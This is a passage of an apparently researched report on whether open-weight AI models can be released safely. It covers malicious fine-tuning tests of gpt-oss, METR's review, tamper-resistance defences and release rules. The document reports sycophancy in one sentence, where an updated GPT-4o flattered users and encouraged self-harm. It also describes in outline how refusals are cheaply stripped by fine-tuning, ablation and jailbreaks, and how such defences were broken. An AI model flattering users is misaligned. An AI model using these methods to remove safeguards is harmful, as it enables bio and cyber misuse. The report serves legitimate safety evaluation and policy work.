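A biology filter can rely on specialised vocabulary, and filtering removed more than 8% of the Deep Ignorance models' training documents with little harm to their general abilities. Skill at cyber attacks is harder to isolate, because finding a security flaw requires reading code closely and noticing what its author overlooked, as programmers do when they fix bugs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) links AI systems' particular strength at finding flaws in public code to the large datasets available for training. A developer who removed everything that teaches this skill might have to remove much of the code in the training data.

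Data for relearning is also plentiful. *RedSage* (2026) assembled 11.8 billion tokens of cybersecurity text, nearly 40 times as much as O'Brien and colleagues used in their attack, and released it with an 8-billion-weight model. Further training on this text and on security exercises improved the model's scores on both general and security tests, which suggests that the two kinds of ability support each other. Records of complex attacks on real systems are scarcer, as *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) points out, so an attacker may find it easier to restore textbook knowledge than the ability to carry out a long operation.

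The same paper argues against removing the skill at all, because defenders need AI that can carry out attacks so they can find weaknesses before criminals do. Filtering would take that ability away from everyone who relies on the open model, while attackers could still use other models.

*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) proposes separating the two uses by attaching a special marker to hazardous passages instead of deleting them. Its cybersecurity test distinguishes practical offensive operations from conceptual or defensive discussion, a division that could also be useful for filters. But the hazardous text stays in the training data, so a developer would need to check whether someone with the weights could recover the knowledge.

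Another method confines the knowledge to particular weights during training, so that the developer can delete those weights before release. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), restoring the deleted knowledge took as many fine-tuning steps as teaching it to a model trained on strictly filtered data. Maiwald and colleagues point out that a developer could keep two versions, a complete one for trusted users and a reduced one for everyone else. That would suit cybersecurity well, but the test removed biology knowledge, which is easier to distinguish from the rest of what a model learns.

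## Fine-tuning a model for harm before releasing it

Filtering training data can leave gaps in what a model knows, but someone with the right data can fill them, and removing a model's refusals can cost less than $5. A developer who publishes weights therefore has to expect that some copies will have no working safeguards. The developer can find out how dangerous such a copy would be through malicious fine-tuning, which means removing the model's safeguards before release, training it to be as dangerous as possible and measuring what it can do.

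A model's abilities after harmful fine-tuning can matter more than the strength of its safeguards. Weak refusals do little damage if the model still can't guide anyone through making a pathogen, but a near-perfect refusal rate is no reason to publish a model that can do so after this training.

The best-documented test of this kind is the one Wallace and colleagues ran on gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two open-weight models that OpenAI released in August 2025. They note that other developers had estimated the danger of open-weight releases from how often the released model refused unsafe prompts. By that measure, gpt-oss-120b looked very safe. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that it answered safely 97.9% to 99.3% of the time when testers added known jailbreaks to harmful requests. When Wallace and colleagues trained the model further and rewarded compliance,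 refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its general abilities on benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

### An attacker with a seven-figure budget

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialised data, and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. They assumed the attacker could do a lot of further training but could not build a comparable model from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they used OpenAI's own most effective reinforcement learning methods, in which a model attempts tasks and an algorithm strengthens the behaviour that earns high scores.

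Building a model costs closer to what altering one does in computing than this suggests. According to the model card, training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that comes to $4.2 million, also a seven-figure sum. The imagined attacker probably lacks the expertise, the data and the money for all the experiments that come before a successful run.

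Wallace and colleagues tested whether such an attacker could push the model to "High" capability, as defined in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling severe risks. In biology, a model reaches this level if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating known biological threats. The framework also covers cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. They left out self-improvement because the model was far from the High level there and they thought a little more training was unlikely to change that.

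OpenAI made separate versions of the model for biology and cybersecurity. It trained the biology version to search the web and to do specialised tasks, including finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It trained the cybersecurity version on hacking exercises in a simulated computer. The paper describes the training only in outline, to avoid giving attackers instructions, and OpenAI did not release the altered weights.

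### From 0.0 to above the experts

The table compares the altered biology model with human experts, with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with three open-weight models of the time: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below the High level. Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse, to estimate a rough upper limit on what an attacker could get by jailbreaking the hosted model.

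| Test | Task | Expert baseline | Altered model compared with experts | Compared with o3 | Compared with other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Written answers about five stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above | Below | About equal to all three |
| Tacit Knowledge | Multiple-choice questions about practical know-how | 80% | Below | One point above | About equal to Kimi K2 |
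| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | Below | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| TroubleshootingBench | Finding errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% | Below | Below | Clearly above |

On Gryphon Free Response, the released model scored 0.0 because it refused to answer, while the altered model scored above the experts. A score of zero for refusing doesn't measure what a model knows. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the altered model's improvement in biology to the loss of refusals and to web browsing. Much of the ability was therefore already in the released weights or available to a model that could search the web.

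A model could beat the experts on this test without being a competent bioweapons adviser, because the expert baseline is approximate and another language model graded the answers against a detailed list of points. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* calls good scores on such benchmarks "highly ambiguous" but treats poor scores as a good sign that a model adds little danger. By that reasoning, the altered model's failures on laboratory procedures are more informative than its success on Gryphon Free Response.

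Those failures are also limited evidence. ProtocolQA has 108 questions, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points from the choice of questions alone. TroubleshootingBench used 52 questions in the comparison with experts, which gives a margin of about 13 points for a score near the expert baseline. Both test whether a model can explain in writing what went wrong in an experiment, not whether a novice with the model's help could carry out the work.

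The choice of expert baseline also matters, because a developer could truthfully describe the same result as above or below expert level. On Tacit Knowledge, the answers experts chose most often score 80%. The model card also gives a baseline of 63%, the score of an individual expert at the 80th percentile, and every model it reports on scored between the two.

The card's results for this test differ slightly from the paper's, and only the card ranks o3 first. The paper's results are for a nearly finished version of gpt-oss and the card's are for the released version, which may explain a difference of about a point.

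SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the altered gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing. SecureBio's experts also questioned the models by hand and, according to OpenAI, found the altered model less reliable and less thorough than o3.

Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for SecureBio's analysis, so OpenAI ran its own comparison and found them competitive with the altered version of gpt-oss. This supported OpenAI's conclusion that releasing gpt-oss would not significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. A few weeks earlier, when DeepSeek R1-0528 was the strongest rival, the evidence would have been weaker.

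### Little gain in cybersecurity

Harmful training improved the model's hacking skills much less. Wallace and colleagues trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system or cracks a code to find hidden text. They then tested it on professional-level challenges left out of the training. The score rose slightly, by less than the margin of error, and according to the model card, it was 3 percentage points below o3's.

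Removing refusals didn't help on these tasks, because the original gpt-oss had never refused them. Browsing hardly helped either, since the trained model didn't try to browse 74% of the time, and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time. Most of the model's failures had little to do with security. It misjudged time limits, used tools incorrectly or gave up on promising approaches too soon. Its original training had already included a lot of practice at these general skills.

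The researchers also used five simulated networks in which a model had to plan an attack and link several steps together. They had no human results for comparison but expected that a cybersecurity professional could complete all five. No model completed any of them unaided. The paper implies that some attempts succeeded when the models received hints, but the card reports that none did.

Attackers can also keep retrying. In the main results, a model passed a challenge if at least one of 12 attempts succeeded. To estimate the effect of more attempts, Wallace and colleagues fitted this formula for the share of challenges solved after *k* tries:

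1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^*α*)

Here *p* is the chance of success on one try, and *α* reflects how similar the tries are. If *α* is 1, the tries are independent. If it is 0.5, 100 tries help only as much as 10 independent ones, because the model tends to repeat its mistakes. On the fitted curve, the model solves 75% of the professional challenges within 367 tries. Someone looking for flaws in published code on a private machine could make that many tries, but someone attacking a live system would risk being noticed long before reaching that number.

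The researchers tried other ways to improve the cybersecurity scores, including training on successful solutions from a stronger model and having gpt-oss choose among several possible next steps. None added more than four percentage points. This makes it less likely that they had chosen a poor training method, although all the attempts gave the model fairly basic tools.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that the altered model had not reached High capability in either area. OpenAI then released the weights.

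### METR's review

Before the release, OpenAI asked outside experts to check its method. One was METR, a research organisation that evaluates what AI models can do. It received an early draft of the paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts from an altered version of o4-mini, on which the researchers had first tried the method. METR did not fine-tune gpt-oss or assess whether OpenAI should release it.

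Recommendations from the review had to concern catastrophic risk and be feasible within 14 business days. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. It says that these terms did not change its conclusions, but that it removed one passage at OpenAI's request.

METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, because o3 had beaten the experts on the other three biology tests OpenAI was then using. A model that also beat them on ProtocolQA might therefore have counted as High. The early version of ProtocolQA overestimated performance, so OpenAI corrected it and tested all the models again. OpenAI also added the training tasks on mistakes in laboratory procedures, spelled out its assumptions about the attacker, and reported results for a version of the model that had lost only its refusals, so that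 readers could tell whether the model was refusing a task or unable to do it.

OpenAI only partly addressed the sixth urgent recommendation, which was to publish clear criteria for High capability. The paper describes the decision as a "holistic process" based on test results, threat models and safeguards. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not disclose the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. The passage that METR removed also concerned this recommendation, and compared the published paper with an earlier draft that OpenAI considers confidential.

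The most serious weakness in the published case for the release is that nobody outside OpenAI can tell how close o3 was to the High threshold. The altered model did worse than o3 on most tests, and OpenAI had placed o3 below High, but METR describes o3 as close to the threshold. Much could depend on whether the unpublished rule uses the 63% or the 80% figure for Tacit Knowledge. METR's statement that o3 beat the experts on three of the four tests seems to rely on the lower figure, since the card reports that no model reached 80%.

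METR reports that OpenAI claimed to have adopted nine of the 17 recommendations, but METR's table lists only eight: five of seven on drawing out the model's abilities, two of six on additional tests, one of three requests for information, and none on mitigation. The difference is probably due to the recommendation about criteria, which METR's table leaves out. The model card lists a clarification of the "preparedness criteria" among the changes OpenAI made.

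The card reports that the reviewers made 22 recommendations in total and that OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 urgent ones. These totals don't quite match METR's count of 17 recommendations, six of them urgent, because the remaining five could bring the urgent total to 11 at most. The organisations may have grouped the recommendations differently, and the discrepancy is too small to affect the results. One urgent recommendation that OpenAI rejected was to drop ProtocolQA from its thresholds because the test covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, arguing that no other test provided the same information.

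### Unequal comparisons

Wallace and colleagues did not put the other open-weight models through the same harmful training. They used jailbreaks to get past those models' refusals on Gryphon Free Response, but gave them no extra training in biology and, in most cases, no web browsing. The comparison therefore underestimates what an attacker could do with those models.

This error is on the cautious side for OpenAI's claim that gpt-oss added little new danger. Suppose the altered gpt-oss scored 50% on a test and an unaltered rival scored 48%, but the same training would raise the rival to 55%. The comparison would suggest that gpt-oss gave attackers 2 new percentage points of capability, when they could already do better with the rival. If an unaltered rival matches the altered gpt-oss, the rival is probably at least as capable. But the study doesn't measure how dangerous the rivals could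 be made, so their developers can't use it to show that their models are safe.

The comparison with o3 is harder to interpret, because a somewhat weaker model without controls could be more useful to an attacker than a stronger one available only through a monitored service. Scoring below o3 is evidence about the model's ability, but only indirect evidence about the danger of releasing it.

Assuming this kind of attacker also leaves out some realistic cases. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains gpt-oss extensively for its own research and then publishes the new weights. The company might mean no harm, but people who could not have paid for the training would get a model more capable than any that OpenAI tested. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that training the model on much more text, such as the documents OpenAI had filtered out, might raise its scores further, although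 halving some of the biology data had made little apparent difference.

In other ways, the test gave the imagined attacker unrealistic advantages. OpenAI's researchers had training software that few others could match, unpublished data built with specialists, and experience with closely related models. They note that assembling some of the data took more expertise than a novice would have. The study is therefore more likely to overestimate what a lone amateur could do than what a government laboratory could do.

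Wallace and colleagues describe their aim as finding "the ceiling for adversarial misuse". According to the model card, however, the hacking results are probably lower bounds, because better tools or methods could raise them substantially. "Lower bound" is the more accurate description of the results of any tampering test. The researchers list some possible shortcomings, including small training sets, no practice on previously unknown flaws in real software, and simple programs for directing the model's work.

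### How quickly the result aged

The tools and training methods that can be used with a model keep improving after its weights are published. An attacker in 2026 can use gpt-oss with better software for directing AI agents than Wallace and colleagues had, and can train it on the outputs of stronger models. Many of its hacking failures came from poor use of time and tools, so better software might reduce them. Nobody can withdraw the weights if a later test gives a worse result, so a developer would need to allow some margin for future improvements when deciding whether to release them.

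The comparison with closed models became outdated even faster. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on a set of capture-the-flag challenges in August 2025, the month gpt-oss came out, and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. In December, OpenAI warned that its upcoming models were likely to reach the High level in cybersecurity. These are closed models, but the best open-weight models now trail the closed frontier by months, so the strongest of them would no longer score below o3.

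Newer open-weight models are also better at the general skills that gpt-oss lacked. Amazon (2026) reports that Ergo, the open-weight model it released on 1 December 2026, scored 74.2% on DeepSWE, a test of software engineering. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9%, and the closed model GPT-5.5, from April, scored 69.2%. A model that can complete long programming tasks has much of the persistence and skill with tools that an attacker would want, so harmful training in cybersecurity might achieve more with Ergo or Kimi than it did with gpt-oss.

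The evidence is less clear for scientific work. On Terminal-Bench Science, Ergo scored 21.3% and Kimi K3.1 Pro 35.7%, compared with 67.9% for OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra. Neither benchmark measures harmful ability, and only a test of the altered model could show how far the skills carry over.

### Tests of the 2026 releases

OpenAI's study appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, but its approach had not yet become standard in the industry. When Casper and colleagues reviewed other developers' reports, they knew of no other tampering test run before a release. Their review predates Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo, so it doesn't show whether Moonshot or Amazon ran such tests on those models.

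Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3 partly overlap with the gpt-oss study, and the working browser exploits that GLM-5.3 produced are much stronger evidence of hacking ability than anything in that study. But Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, ran the tests after the model was public, so the results came too late to inform Z.ai's decision to publish the weights, though they could still warn defenders. The tests also don't show how much better at hacking the model would become with further training in cybersecurity.

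AISI, a government institute, has tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro and found that attackers can already use the models' considerable hacking skills without altering the weights. AISI also estimated how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, but that estimate compares models with one another. A developer would still need a separate test to learn how dangerous a particular model could become after harmful training.

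Company safety rules don't necessarily require developers to test a model by fine-tuning it for harm before release. Amazon's safety framework for its most advanced models sets "Critical Capability Thresholds". One example covers models that could guide malicious actors in developing and using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If an evaluation shows that a model has crossed a threshold, the development team must apply appropriate safeguards. For an open-weight model, such an evaluation is useful only if it happens before release and covers what the model could do after an attacker modifies it.

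## What release decisions should rest on

Before release, a developer can train a model for harm to estimate what an attacker could turn it into. The developer still has to decide whether to publish the weights, and people disagree about how much danger is acceptable and what to compare it with.

### Matching claims to tests

The table lists five claims a developer might make about an open-weight model and a test that could support each one.

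| Claim | Test that could support it | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Safe for ordinary users | Send the published model a random sample of realistic requests, under several system prompts | What happens once someone changes the weights |
| Safe after accidental fine-tuning | Fine-tune copies on a range of harmless tasks, then repeat the prompt test on each copy | Deliberate tampering |
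| Costly to misuse | Have an outside team try several kinds of tampering within a stated budget, and report its most harmful usable copy | Larger budgets, new methods, and stripped copies that other people share |
| Not dangerous even when stripped | Remove the safeguards, train the model for harm, and measure what it can do | Better tools and data that appear later |
| Adds little to existing dangers | Put the strongest available models through the same harmful training and compare | How far the danger rises over many releases |

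If a developer can show that a model isn't dangerous even with its safeguards removed, the developer doesn't also need to show that the safeguards are hard to remove.

Few developers publish enough evidence. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. They found that one family met all four of their proposed standards for evaluating such models, and that most met none.

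Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes a more thorough approach. Before publishing its Inkling models, the company ran a fine-tuning study to draw out their worst-case abilities and gave four outside organisations early access for testing. Inkling is another case, after gpt-oss, of a developer reporting harmful fine-tuning before a release.

### Judging the model without its safeguards

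The strictest rule is to ask whether the model would be acceptable without its safeguards. Tse and colleagues adopt a version of this rule, in which developers assess what a well-resourced attacker could get out of an open-weight model through fine-tuning. They sort models into green, yellow and red zones and recommend full publication only in the green zone, where the risk is acceptable even for "uncensored or maliciously fine-tuned variants".

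OpenAI holds that a rigorous assessment should cover the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify a model. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026) calls open models "a public good" as long as they lack dangerous capabilities. Amodei runs Anthropic, which keeps the weights of its Claude models private. On this view, a release should depend on what the model can do rather than how often it refuses.

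The best argument for the rule is that its result doesn't change when somebody finds a new way to remove refusals. The rule also gives developers a reason to filter dangerous knowledge out of the training data.

But the rule, like any claim about tampering, must state the limit it assumes on an attacker's resources. Tse and colleagues distinguish four kinds of attacker: ordinary users with ready-made tools, skilled developers with one machine, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to those of the model's developer. Because copies with their safeguards removed spread, the limit should reflect the most capable attackers who are likely to share their results, even if most attackers are amateurs.

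Critics can object that the rule blocks some releases for no benefit. If attackers can already download an equally dangerous model, withholding another one does little to stop them.

### Giving credit for safeguards that raise the cost

A developer might instead argue that a safeguard deserves credit if it makes misuse harder, even if a determined attacker can remove it. Tamirisa and colleagues defend tamper resistance this way, as a reasonable precaution against foreseeable harm. Tse and colleagues see some value even in filters that anyone with the weights can switch off, because they prevent accidents, deter unsophisticated users and give other companies a starting point for building protections.

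Casper and colleagues point out that even when a model withstands thousands of steps of fine-tuning, running those steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They consider it unclear whether anyone can build in enough resistance to create a meaningful barrier.

Sharing makes the problem worse. Suppose *N* people each try to strip a model and publish the result, and each has an independent chance *s* of succeeding. The chance that at least one stripped copy appears is

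1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*

If 10 people try independently and each has a 10% chance of defeating the safeguard, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65%. With 50 people, it is over 99%. To keep it below 5% with 10 people, the developer would need a safeguard that fails only about once in 200 attempts. No defence has come close to that in independent tests.

A developer who claims credit for a safeguard therefore has to say which attackers it expects to stop and for how long.

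### Judging only the added danger

Many people assess a release by its marginal risk, the danger it adds beyond what existing models and tools make possible. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a high-level consensus on evaluating the risks of greater openness this way. Abbate and Lekas, of the software trade association SIIA, asked the US standards agency NIST to consider a marginal-risk framework in its guidance on misuse.

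The argument is strongest for a model that is less capable than others already available. Holding it back would deprive researchers and businesses of its benefits, while attackers would use something better. OpenAI relied partly on this reasoning for gpt-oss. Thinking Machines Lab relied mainly on it for Inkling, because neither Inkling model was among the most capable available.

How safe an open-weight release looks depends heavily on which alternatives the developer compares it with. The *International AI Safety Report* includes closed models among them, but comparing the release only with hosted models, which have filters and account bans, can make it look too safe.

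Models with equal scores can also differ in how dangerous they are. *Beyond Release* (2025) distinguishes releasing a model from making it accessible. Many researchers lack the computing power to run a large open-weight model, while a simple interface can let malicious people with few computer skills use an open or closed model. OpenAI compressed gpt-oss so that the larger version fits on one 80-gigabyte GPU and the smaller one runs in 16 gigabytes of memory. A model this easy to run could add danger even if its scores only matched those of one that needs a room full of servers.

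Thinking Machines Lab calls a finding that a model doesn't advance dangerous capabilities "important but not sufficient". It also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, its accessibility or the ease of customising it could make harmful abilities easier to use.

Advocates of openness sometimes overlook that the same comparison applies to benefits. If a rival open-weight model is so similar that a new release adds almost no danger, the release probably also adds few new abilities for honest users. It may still be cheaper, better in a particular language or available on better terms, but the developer has to argue that separately.

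### Does each release raise the baseline?

Suppose a danger threshold lies at 60 points on some test, the best open-weight model scores 40, and developers may publish any model that beats the current best by up to two points. After ten releases, the best open-weight model could score 60, even though every developer followed the rule and each release changed very little.

Tse and colleagues acknowledge that small increases in risk can compound across releases, and they recommend that developers periodically review the cumulative increase. The baseline has moved in cybersecurity. OpenAI's altered gpt-oss couldn't complete a simulated network attack unaided in August 2025, while GLM-5.3, released a year later, produced working browser exploits. A release that looks ordinary next to GLM-5.3 would have been alarming a year earlier. However, these results come from different tests, and nobody has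 shown that marginal-risk reasoning caused the change.

Defenders of the rule can reply that a developer isn't responsible for danger that would exist anyway. If a competitor will publish an equally capable model in three months, holding back delays the danger by three months at most. If the expected harm is *h* per month, the release adds at most 3*h*, however dangerous the model is in absolute terms.

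This reply works well for a developer who is catching up but poorly for one who is ahead. Two companies with equally advanced models could each publish their weights because they believe the other is about to, even though neither would otherwise have gone first. The first release can also bring the next one forward, because published weights let less wealthy groups build on existing systems, which Tse and colleagues count among the benefits of openness.

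A developer could stop this drift by comparing new models with a fixed baseline, or by combining the marginal test with an absolute limit. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, reproduced in *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), contains something like a fixed baseline. Companies that sign the code can skip some requirements if a model is similar to a "safe reference model". The reference model must have reached the market before the code appeared in July 2025, or its developer must have completed a full risk assessment. A model that skipped requirements this way hasn't had the full assessment, so it apparently can't serve as the reference for the next one.

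The code, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, exempts a model from the commitment to protect weights against theft if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. This is a sensible rule about theft, because a thief would gain little. But each stronger open-weight release raises this baseline, which can reduce the number of closed models whose weights the companies have promised to guard.

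### Weighing the benefits of openness

Some people who want more openness base their case on its benefits rather than on low risk. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* calls open-weight systems "the lifeblood of open research and innovation in AI", and credits them with increasing transparency, allowing widespread adversarial testing and reducing market concentration. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute thinks the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a concentration of power, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review.

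In July 2026, while US officials were considering restrictions on Chinese models, dozens of technology companies signed a letter opposing curbs on open models. The signatories included Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Satya Nadella of Microsoft. In *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026), Harry Godfrey of the Little Tech Association warns that a ban would threaten the existence of hundreds of companies that use such models. Nvidia and Anthropic have opposing commercial interests in this debate, since Nvidia sells the chips that run open models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

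Different benefits require different kinds of access. A hospital that can't send patient records to another company needs a model on its own machines. Researchers who study a model's activations need access to its internals, but a developer could give that access to approved groups. For competition, rivals must be free to change and resell the model. The benefits to research alone may therefore justify much less than publishing the weights.

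Security is the most disputed benefit. Defenders can run an open-weight model privately to look for flaws in their own systems, and Tse and colleagues expect this to speed up their responses. Revell (2026), in *Anthropic’s Amodei defends open-weight stance following critique from Palantir’s Karp*, reports that Amodei disputes that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. Thinking Machines Lab, which publishes weights, considers the balance uncertain because people can use the same skill to patch a flaw or to exploit it on many unpatched systems.

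In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) gives another argument for releasing models. Most capable open-weight models are Chinese, and Hedlin wants the United States to develop safer ones so that it doesn't cede the field. A safer alternative could protect ordinary users who switch to it, but it would do little to stop attackers, who can keep using whichever model has the weakest safeguards.

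### Weights cannot be recalled

A company that keeps a model's weights closed can still release them later, but it can't take them back once they are public. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside testers found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. OpenAI can't do this with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

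A safeguard in published weights has to withstand attacks that nobody has invented yet. Meta released Llama 2 in 2023, and in 2024 Arditi and colleagues described how refusal ablation removes its refusals. Even if Meta had tested the model thoroughly against the methods known in 2023, it couldn't have fixed the copies people had already downloaded.

Defences designed to resist tampering have not lasted long either. Qi, Wei and colleagues published attacks on TAR a little over four months after its developers first posted it, and on RepNoise less than seven months after. If a safeguard has a constant 10% chance of failing each month, it has a 28% chance (0.9¹²) of surviving a year. The 10% is only an illustration, but a developer who relies on a safeguard is implicitly estimating how likely it is to last for as long as the model remains useful to attackers.

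A model's abilities can also grow after release. Casper and colleagues warn of "capability overhangs", where a little fine-tuning or a better reasoning method raises a model well above its advertised level.

On the other hand, the danger from a published model can shrink as software companies fix the flaws it can find and newer models make it less attractive to attackers. These changes reduce some dangers more than others. For example, an old model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen can still do so after better models appear.

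The EU code takes some account of these changes. Signatories must include a safety margin for later capability improvements and for capabilities that tests failed to draw out. They must also explain under which foreseeable conditions their reasons for releasing a model would no longer hold. The code lists withdrawal and recall among the possible responses. Developers can withdraw a hosted model if such a condition arises, but they can only warn people about an open-weight one.

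### Releasing in stages

Developers have options between keeping a model private and publishing its weights. They can give vetted researchers access, offer the model through a monitored service with or without hosted fine-tuning, limit downloads to approved users, or wait. Thinking Machines Lab recommends choosing "the most open option the evidence supports" at each stage and using the lessons from that stage to decide on the next. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also argues for selective openness, partly to keep safe openness possible when models become more capable and harder to govern.

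In a staged release, a developer who offers the model through a hosted service can see how people try to misuse it with prompts, but learns little about tampering. Offering a fine-tuning service provides more information about tampering. Casper and colleagues expect that a developer using such a service as a trial for open release would usually leave the training data unrestricted, to see realistic misuse. The trial carries some danger, but the developer keeps the altered copies on its own machines and can delete them.

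Approved downloads are riskier, since one leak makes the weights public. Casper and colleagues discuss several technical ways to share a model without handing over everything:

- The developer can keep some layers on its own server while users run the rest. This slows the model down, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing layers, especially if there are only a few.
- It can tie the model to particular secure hardware, which many smaller organisations couldn't afford.
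- It can encrypt the model so that it runs only on inputs the developer has also encrypted. Current systems manage this for models with tens of millions of weights, and gpt-oss-120b has about 117 billion.

Waiting has a cost, because honest users go without the model. Let *b* be the benefit of a month's access, *m* the number of months, *H* the harm from publishing a model that turns out to be too dangerous, and *p* the chance that the delay reveals the problem in time. Waiting is worthwhile if

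*pH* > *mb*

If the harm from a release would be 100 times its monthly benefit, a three-month delay is worthwhile when it has more than a 3% chance of revealing the problem. A delay without new tests is unlikely to reveal anything, but it can still help if defenders use the time. This is easier in cybersecurity, where companies can patch software in weeks, than in biology, where measures such as screening DNA orders take longer to put in place.

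Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 gave some defenders a head start, but it didn't make the model's safeguards durable. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.ai first let vetted security partners evaluate the model, then widened access, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Anthropic's researchers got past the published model's safeguards in most of their simulated tests. Under the green-zone standard that Z.ai helped write a few months later, the evaluations should have established that GLM-5.3 posed an acceptable risk even with its safeguards removed.

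A developer may also offer a model only as a hosted service, which keeps it under the developer's control but denies users the benefits of running it locally. Users who need those benefits may then turn to an open-weight model instead, possibly one with weaker safeguards.

### What current rules require

Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* describes developers deciding alone whether to publish weights, "with no shared standards to guide them". Governments, standards bodies and companies have written guidance relevant to modified models, but much of it lets developers choose the tests.

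The EU code comes close to requiring tampering tests. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. The table shows the provisions that matter most for open-weight models. The last column is an interpretation of the text, not an official ruling.

| Provision | What signatories agree to do | Are prompt tests enough for an open-weight model? |
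|---|---|---|
| Measure 5.1 | Make safeguards "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)", considering how they release the model | Probably not, since publishing the weights makes fine-tuning attacks possible |
| Appendix 3.2 | Match the ability of likely attackers to draw out what the model can do | No, if those attackers would fine-tune it |
| Appendix 3.3 | Test safeguards under attack, as far as the decision depends on them | No, if the decision relies on refusals |
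| Appendix 3.4 | Give evaluators adequate access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate | No, since evaluators may need more than the finished model |
| Appendix 2.2 | Show that a model is similar to a safe reference model before claiming exemptions | Benchmark scores are necessary but not sufficient |

Because Measure 5.1 uses the word "or", a developer could argue that jailbreak tests alone satisfy it and that the code gives fine-tuning attacks only as an example. That argument would be hard to reconcile with the requirement to match likely attackers, who can fine-tune any model they download. But a signatory who expects no attacker to fine-tune a model could disagree. The code also doesn't specify a number of steps, a budget or a list of attacks.

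Appendix 3.3 is also consistent with the rule of judging a model without its safeguards. A developer who has shown that the model isn't dangerous without them doesn't depend on refusals, and so needs less evidence that refusals are durable. A developer can't easily use a hosted model as the safe reference for an open-weight one, because the code lists release strategy and "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails" among the sources of risk, and the two models differ in both.

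People who modify models can take on legal duties. Tse and colleagues explain that under the EU rules, someone who significantly changes a model's capabilities, generality or systemic risk becomes its provider. This may influence a company that adapts a model for sale, but an anonymous person who uploads a copy without its safeguards is unlikely to file a risk assessment.

In January 2025, the U.S. AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, published the second draft of its misuse guidance, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1). Abbate and Lekas had criticised an earlier draft for concentrating on model developers, and NIST added advice for other organisations in the AI supply chain. This advice matters for open-weight models because a company that adapts a model or a platform that distributes it can introduce a dangerous change. Guidelines of this kind do not require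 companies to run a particular test.

China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, has published an AI safety governance framework that addresses open-source models. According to Tse and colleagues, the committee wants model providers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, tell users about the risks and their security responsibilities, and specify prohibited uses. A developer could do all of this without testing whether the safeguards survive tampering, or even running a prompt test.

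Company frameworks vary, and some companies went a long time without one. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares eight AI companies with the EU code. It lists frameworks for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud, all three of which publish open-weight models. Z.ai has since written a framework with Concordia AI that describes testing under adversarial fine-tuning as a necessary step for open-weight releases.

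OpenAI's handling of gpt-oss shows that a company may be free to decide whether to test for tampering under a framework. OpenAI first confirmed that the unaltered model stayed below its thresholds for high capability. It then presented what attackers could achieve by fine-tuning the model as an additional question.

Amodei wants mandatory safety testing before the release of any model, open or closed. For open-weight models, this requirement would change little unless the tests covered tampering with the weights. Otherwise, developers could pass by training a model to refuse harmful requests, and anyone could remove the refusals on the day of release.

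### One decision under four rules

Suppose a developer wants to publish a model's weights and has four results:

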